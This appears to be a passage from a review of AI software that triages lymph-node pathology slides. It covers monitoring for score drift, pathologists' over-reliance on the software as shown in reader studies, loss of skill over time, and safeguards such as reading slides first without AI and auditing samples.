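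Laboratories should track the upper zone as well as the lower one. The share of biopsies below BRAVE's lower cut-off changed only from 83.3% to 76.9%, which might not have raised concern, but the share above the upper cut-off fell from 13.1% to 0.7%. In the first 100 new biopsies, a laboratory would have expected about 13 typical positives and seen about one, an early warning that cancers were getting lower scores.

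A more formal check is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which the BRAVE researchers used on groups of difficult cases. It measures the largest gap between two sets of scores:

$$D = \max_s \left| F_{\text{old}}(s) - F_{\text{new}}(s) \right|$$

Here $F(s)$ is the share of slides that score $s$ or less. The laboratory should compare positive and negative slides separately, so that a change in prevalence is not mistaken for a shift in scores. For the cancers in BRAVE's biopsies, $D$ was at least 0.79, because about 19% of the older ones and 97% of the new ones scored below the upper cut-off.

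The BRAVE researchers compared five negative lymph-node cases with distorted tissue against 326 negative cases overall and found no significant difference (P = 0.09). However, a test with only five cases can miss a large shift. $D$ was 0.52 and would have had to exceed about 0.6 to be significant.

Errors above the upper cut-off are easy to monitor, because a pathologist opens those slides anyway and will notice if the PPV falls. To find errors below the lower cut-off, the laboratory still has to read a random sample of the slides set aside. If that sample or the other checks reveal missed metastases, the laboratory should go back to reading every slide while it chooses a new cut-off and tests it on fresh slides.

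## Over-reliance: what pathologists do when the software is wrong

Having a pathologist read every slide protects patients only if the pathologist still finds what the software misses. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a wrong software result in a case the reader would have judged correctly alone. Experiments on throat biopsies, tumour-cell estimates and mammograms suggest it happens. The lymph-node studies contain very little evidence either way, mainly because their software missed few metastases.

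### Missing marks, false marks and unsearched tissue

If the software misses a metastasis and the pathologist calls the slide clean because nothing is marked, the pathologist has accepted a false negative. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026), a review that also covers automation in general, calls this an omission error, meaning that the operator fails to act because the machine gives no warning. Accepting a false alarm, for example by calling a marked cluster of histiocytes cancer, is a commission error.

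Pathologists can also search less outside the marked regions, and so miss metastases even on slides with many marks. For example, the software might wrongly outline seven blood vessels and leave one small metastasis unmarked. The pathologist dismisses all seven outlines and moves on without searching the rest of the tissue. In stomach cancer, a pathologist might confirm a marked metastasis in one node and overlook an unmarked one in another node on the same slide. A reader study would still score that slide as correctly called positive, but the count of positive nodes, and possibly the cancer's stage, would be wrong.

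Reading times are consistent with pathologists searching less. Kalykakis and colleagues report that pathologists read negative slides 1.41 times as fast with LYDIA. One of the Gothenburg pathologists read negative slides too fast to have searched them thoroughly.

### How a good average can hide the harm

Suppose the software marks the tumour on a share $s$ of the slides with metastasis. Let $d_1$ be the pathologist's detection rate on those slides, and $d_0$ the detection rate on the slides whose tumour the software missed. The pathologist's sensitivity with the software is then

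$$Se_{\text{with AI}} = s\,d_1 + (1-s)\,d_0$$

If the software's sensitivity is 95%, and pathologists find 98% of the metastases it marks and 60% of those it misses, their overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 96.1%. If they stop searching unmarked slides properly and find only 10% of the metastases the software misses, their overall sensitivity is still 93.6%.

Suppose the same pathologists have a sensitivity of 85% without the software, and find 60% of the metastases that it would miss. The table shows how many they would find on 1,000 slides with metastasis. All the numbers are invented.

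| | Software marks the tumour (950 slides) | Software misses it (50 slides) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 820 | 30 | 850 |
| With AI, still searching | 931 | 30 | 961 |
| With AI, over-reliant | 931 | 5 | 936 |

A reader study of the over-reliant pathologists would find that sensitivity rose from 85.0% to 93.6%. That increase combines 111 extra detections with the loss of 25 metastases, in other patients, that the pathologists would have found without the software. Even if they missed all 50 metastases that the software left unmarked, their sensitivity would be 93.1%, still above the unaided figure. In this example, comparing the averages therefore could not reveal over-reliance, however severe it was.

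Even if its pathologists over-rely on the software, a hospital should probably still use it, because they would make 86 more detections overall than without it. Pathologists who used the software's marks and also kept searching would avoid the 25 losses and make 961 detections.

Better software makes the harm harder to measure. If the software marked 99% of metastases, the same fall in $d_0$ would lower the average by only half a percentage point. Pathologists would also see fewer of its mistakes, which would give them more reason to trust it.

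### Missed carcinomas in throat biopsies

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of this problem in pathology. Eight French pathologists classified 115 slides of throat biopsies as no dysplasia, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia means abnormal cells that may turn into cancer. Each pathologist read every slide with and without AI, at least two weeks apart, and the researchers randomised which came first. With AI, they saw the software's predicted category, a heat map and a confidence score labelled "high" or "low".

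AI raised the pathologists' average sensitivity for carcinoma from 82.7% to 88.8%. Eight pathologists read each of the 39 slides with carcinoma with AI assistance, and they missed the carcinoma in 35 of these 312 readings. In 19 of the 35, the software had missed it too.

The published figures are enough to fill in the formula. The software's own sensitivity was 84.6%, so it recognised 33 of the 39 carcinomas and missed six. On the 33, the assisted pathologists were right in about 94% of readings. On the six, they were right in 29 of 48 readings, or 60%. (The paper's breakdown adds up to 34 missed diagnoses instead of 35, which makes almost no difference here.)

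In five of the 19 shared errors, the same pathologist had correctly diagnosed the carcinoma without AI. This is better evidence of over-reliance than the 60% detection rate on the six slides, which could also reflect how difficult the slides were. The five errors occurred on four slides. One had carcinoma hidden under a normal-looking surface, one had crushed tissue, and two had tissue cut at an angle. The pathologists missed the carcinomas on the remaining two slides without AI as well.

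Five reversals are not many, and AI may not have caused them all. A pathologist who reads a hard slide twice without software will sometimes be right once and wrong once. On the six slides the software got wrong, the pathologists' unaided detection rate was at most 34 of 48 (71%), and lower if AI prompted some of the 29 correct readings made with it. AI therefore lowered their overall detection rate on these slides by at most 10 percentage points. Across all 39 carcinomas, they made about 19 more correct diagnoses with AI than without it.

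Experience seems to have affected how serious the errors were. One head-and-neck specialist missed the carcinoma by accepting the software's prediction of high-grade dysplasia, a diagnosis that would still lead to close attention. Another also missed the carcinoma, but rejected the software's prediction of low-grade dysplasia and diagnosed high-grade dysplasia instead. Two less experienced pathologists accepted predictions of low-grade dysplasia or no dysplasia, which could delay treatment much longer. The pattern is plausible but rests on a handful of readings by four people.

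All six of the software's wrong predictions had a low confidence score, which appeared on the screen. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that the less experienced pathologists ignored the warning, even though everyone had received a written guide and a video tutorial. They suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions but did not test one.

### Tumour-cell estimates under time pressure

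Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, which laboratories need to know before some genetic tests. They judged 20 images without the software and, two weeks later, the same images with its estimate in view. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The software was a real program, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

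The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the software's side of the threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these and gave up a correct answer in 38, or 7% of all assisted estimates, which the researchers report as the automation bias rate. As in the formula, the average still improved despite the lost correct answers, with average error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

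The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including the many in which the software was right and could not have misled anyone. If the participant had been right and the software wrong in, say, 140 of them, the 38 changes would be 27% of the correct answers the software could have overturned. But participants estimated each image only once without the software, and some of the 38 changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, since a person who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later.

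Time pressure did not make the lost answers more frequent: there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The errors were larger under pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4, but with only 19 cases in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The same team published two further analyses of the same 28 people and the same estimates, so these add detail but are not independent confirmation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how far participants moved towards the software. If $I$ is the first estimate, $A$ the software's and $F$ the final one, they define reliance as

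$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - I| + |F - A|}$$

Reliance is 0 for someone who keeps their own figure and 1 for someone who adopts the software's. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (P = 0.017). This difference is better evidence that time pressure has an effect than the 19 cases in each group. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, on a four-step scale from under five years to more than 15. Participants also relied less on the software if they had been confident without it, and more if they felt confident while using it.

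In a regression on all 560 estimates, the final estimate rose by 0.55 points for every point in the participant's own first estimate and by 0.44 for every point in the software's. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as anchoring, or giving too much weight to a number one has just seen. But a weight near one half isn't necessarily a mistake, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates is more accurate than using either alone. It is more worrying that participants still moved towards the software, though less, when its estimate was worse than their own.

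In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues looked at cases in which the participant's first estimate was already wrong. The software's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate when its error was similar to the participant's, compared with 0.43 when the two estimates were far apart. Participants were also more confident when the errors were similar, at 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24. The weights are less certain than the difference in confidence, because it is hard to separate the effects of two estimates in a regression when they are close together. Similarly, a pathologist who overlooks a deposit in a lymph node could become more confident that the slide is clear if the software hasn't marked the deposit either.

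None of the three papers tests lymph-node triage. Their participants could see the tumour and estimated how much there was as a percentage, which can be averaged with someone else's estimate. A pathologist screening a lymph node has to search a large slide for a deposit that may not exist, then give a yes-or-no answer on whether the node contains metastasis.

### Planted errors in mammograms

Researchers can measure over-reliance more directly by introducing errors deliberately. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

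| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are far too large to be ordinary inconsistency. Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. But they were choosing a grade on a scale of suspicion, where neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart, and a wrong suggestion may influence that choice more than it would influence a decision about whether a node contains cancer. Experience helped here, as it did in the throat and tumour-cell studies, but it did not remove the problem in any of them.

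### Lymph-node slides that the software got wrong

To measure $d_0$ for lymph nodes, researchers would need results from slides with metastases that the software missed. Most reader studies had few or no such slides.

| Software | Slides or specimens with metastasis | Missed by the software |
|---|---|---|
| LYNA | 46 | 0 |
| Gothenburg bladder-cancer program | 19 | 0 |
| Sun Yat-sen bladder-cancer program | 120 | 2 |
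| Visiopharm app, AI arm of CONFIDENT-B | 25 | 7 |

Vazzano et al. and Kalykakis et al. report only averages over all slides, so their results could hide a fall in $d_0$ like the one in the invented example.

By a rough calculation from CONFIDENT-B, pathologists found tumour in at most three of the seven specimens that the app missed in the AI arm, because they recognised isolated tumour cells in only three specimens and missed the unmarked micrometastasis. Over-reliance may not explain these misses, since unaided pathologists might have done no better. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues later ran the app on the specimens from the arm without AI. It missed four, all with isolated tumour cells, and the unaided pathologists had missed the same four.

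Over-reliance could lose more detections in stomach cancer, where pathologists working alone find many of the positive nodes the program misses. In Huang and colleagues' test on 1,156 nodes, the program missed 32 positive nodes at its balanced cut-off. Three pathologists who read the nodes without it missed 9, 16 and 20. Even if all their misses were among the program's 32, they found at least 23, 16 and 12 of those nodes, or 72%, 50% and 38%. An unaided $d_0$ of around 60% is therefore realistic for stomach cancer. Nobody measured how many of those nodes the same pathologists found when they used the program and it left the nodes unhighlighted.

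The Chang Gung study does break down its results by software error for false alarms. The program's wrong highlights accounted for nearly all of the false-positive calls that readers made with AI.

Measuring $d_0$ with ordinary slides would take an enormous study. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% requires about 95 missed slides in each mode. If the software misses 2% of metastases, that means nearly 5,000 slides with metastasis. Collecting known misses, such as the 60 metastases that UPATHLN's classifier missed, and mixing them into a reader study would be far cheaper. The study shouldn't include too many misses, because readers who keep noticing the software's errors will stop trusting it. But Dratsch and colleagues found a large effect even though 30% of their later suggestions were wrong.

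### "Experienced pathologists dismiss false alerts easily"

Developers and pathologists often respond to concerns about software errors by saying that false alerts do little harm. Vazzano and colleagues write that high false-positive rates don't usually challenge experienced pathologists, who can tell tumour from crushed lymphocytes and macrophages and can order IHC in harder cases. Experience at Utrecht and in the LYNA study supports this. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* (2024) describes a study by Tolkach in which pathologists even found false alerts useful, because the alerts marked areas that deserved extra staining.

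This is mostly right about false alerts, with stomach cancer as the main exception, but it doesn't apply to false negatives. When the software raises a false alert, the pathologist only has to identify the tissue it flagged, and pathologists are very good at that. When it misses a deposit, the pathologist has to decide to search the slide thoroughly, with no sign that it needs it, and then notice something that may be smaller than a millimetre. Long experience with histiocytes doesn't help the pathologist find the right part of the node to look at.

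In the throat-biopsy study, Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that the software misclassified three cases of high-grade dysplasia as carcinoma. The pathologists corrected all three, although two had high confidence scores. When the software missed a carcinoma, the pathologists also missed it in 40% of readings. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the software's published specificity implies six false alarms, not three.

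The instructions for reading the software's output can increase over-reliance. In the Ohio State study, Vazzano and colleagues write that a map with no coloured label indicated no tumour. A pathologist who takes that literally has no reason to search an unmarked slide. At Utrecht, three of the four pathologists who used the app agreed that they trusted its output, and the fourth was neutral. In a laboratory without Utrecht's routine IHC, nothing would catch a metastasis missed in this way.

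Pathologists can also miss metastases that the software has marked, as happened with a micrometastasis in CONFIDENT-B. Frequent false alerts may contribute to such misses by leading pathologists to expect that a mark is false.

### Loss of skill over time

Over-reliance affects a pathologist's search only while the software is on, but a pathologist who has lost skill searches less well with or without it. In the formula, over-reliance lowers $d_0$ but not unaided sensitivity, while loss of skill lowers both.

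*Perineural invasion in solid tumors* (2026), a review about cancer that grows along nerves, argues that pathologists could become worse at catching the software's errors if it does the routine screening, because they would get less practice at spotting subtle cases. This mechanism is plausible, but the review does not measure it.

The reader studies of lymph nodes can't test whether pathologists who rely on AI lose skill through lack of practice, because the studies lasted weeks and such a loss would presumably take months or years. A proper test would measure the same pathologists without AI before their laboratory introduced the software and again a year or two later, along with colleagues elsewhere who had never used it. Trainees would need a separate study, because those who learn to read nodes with the software's marks already on them may never acquire the skill.

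The two problems also make each other harder to measure. If pathologists in a crossover study have used software for years, that use may have made their unaided readings worse, which would make the software appear to help more.

### Safeguards

**Reading first without AI.** The pathologist searches the slide and records a call before seeing the software's marks. In the invented example this would give 961 detections. The first search would find 30 of the 50 metastases that the software misses, and the remaining detections would be metastases that the software marks. This is the strongest protection of the four, but it takes longer than unaided reading, so it loses the time saving. It also depends on the first search staying thorough when the pathologist knows that help is coming. A laboratory should require an IHC stain before anyone withdraws a positive first call because the software found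 nothing. Otherwise the absence of a mark could still lead a pathologist to abandon a correct diagnosis, as the software's estimates led some participants to do in the time-pressure study.

A cheaper safeguard is to switch the software off for a random tenth of slides. This directly prevents over-reliance only on those slides, but it also keeps pathologists in practice and lets the laboratory keep measuring their unaided skill.

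**Auditing a random sample of typical negatives** shows how often the software and the laboratory's routine both miss a metastasis. Metastases are so rare among these slides that the audit in the earlier worked example needed about 960 of them, assuming a perfect auditor. An auditor who finds 60% of such deposits would need about 1,600 slides, and one who knows that the software called them all negative may find fewer. Staining the 960 slides with IHC would make the audit more reliable and would cost about €24,000 at Utrecht's prices. Auditing is worth doing to catch a large failure, but it is too slow to protect individual patients.

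A laboratory can measure $d_0$ directly by adding archived slides to the daily work under invented patient names, using slides with confirmed metastases that the software fails to mark. One slide a week would give about 50 results in a year. If the pathologists found 30 of the metastases, the estimate would be 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. That is too imprecise to judge one person, but precise enough to distinguish 60% from 10%. The laboratory has to keep the invented cases out of real patients' records and avoid slides that its pathologists might remember. Pathologists who know about the test slides may also search harder, which would make the laboratory safer but the measurement less typical of ordinary work.

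A confidence score can help only if the software is uncertain when it is wrong and the pathologist acts on the score. The throat-biopsy study met the first condition, since all six missed carcinomas had low scores, but only partly met the second. Its results suggest hiding low-confidence predictions instead. The pathologists would then have seen none of those six wrong predictions, and they would have lost little, because on low-confidence slides agreement with the reference diagnosis was almost the same with AI as without it (0.533 and 0.522 on a scale where 1 is perfect). On high-confidence slides, AI raised agreement from 0.731 to 0.809.

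For lymph nodes, the equivalent would be to send an uncertain slide to the pathologist with no map and a notice that the software has not assessed it. UPATHLN already refers uncertain nodes in a similar way. But neither hiding a prediction nor referring a node protects against errors made with high confidence, so the inserted positives should include some slides that the software called negative with high confidence.
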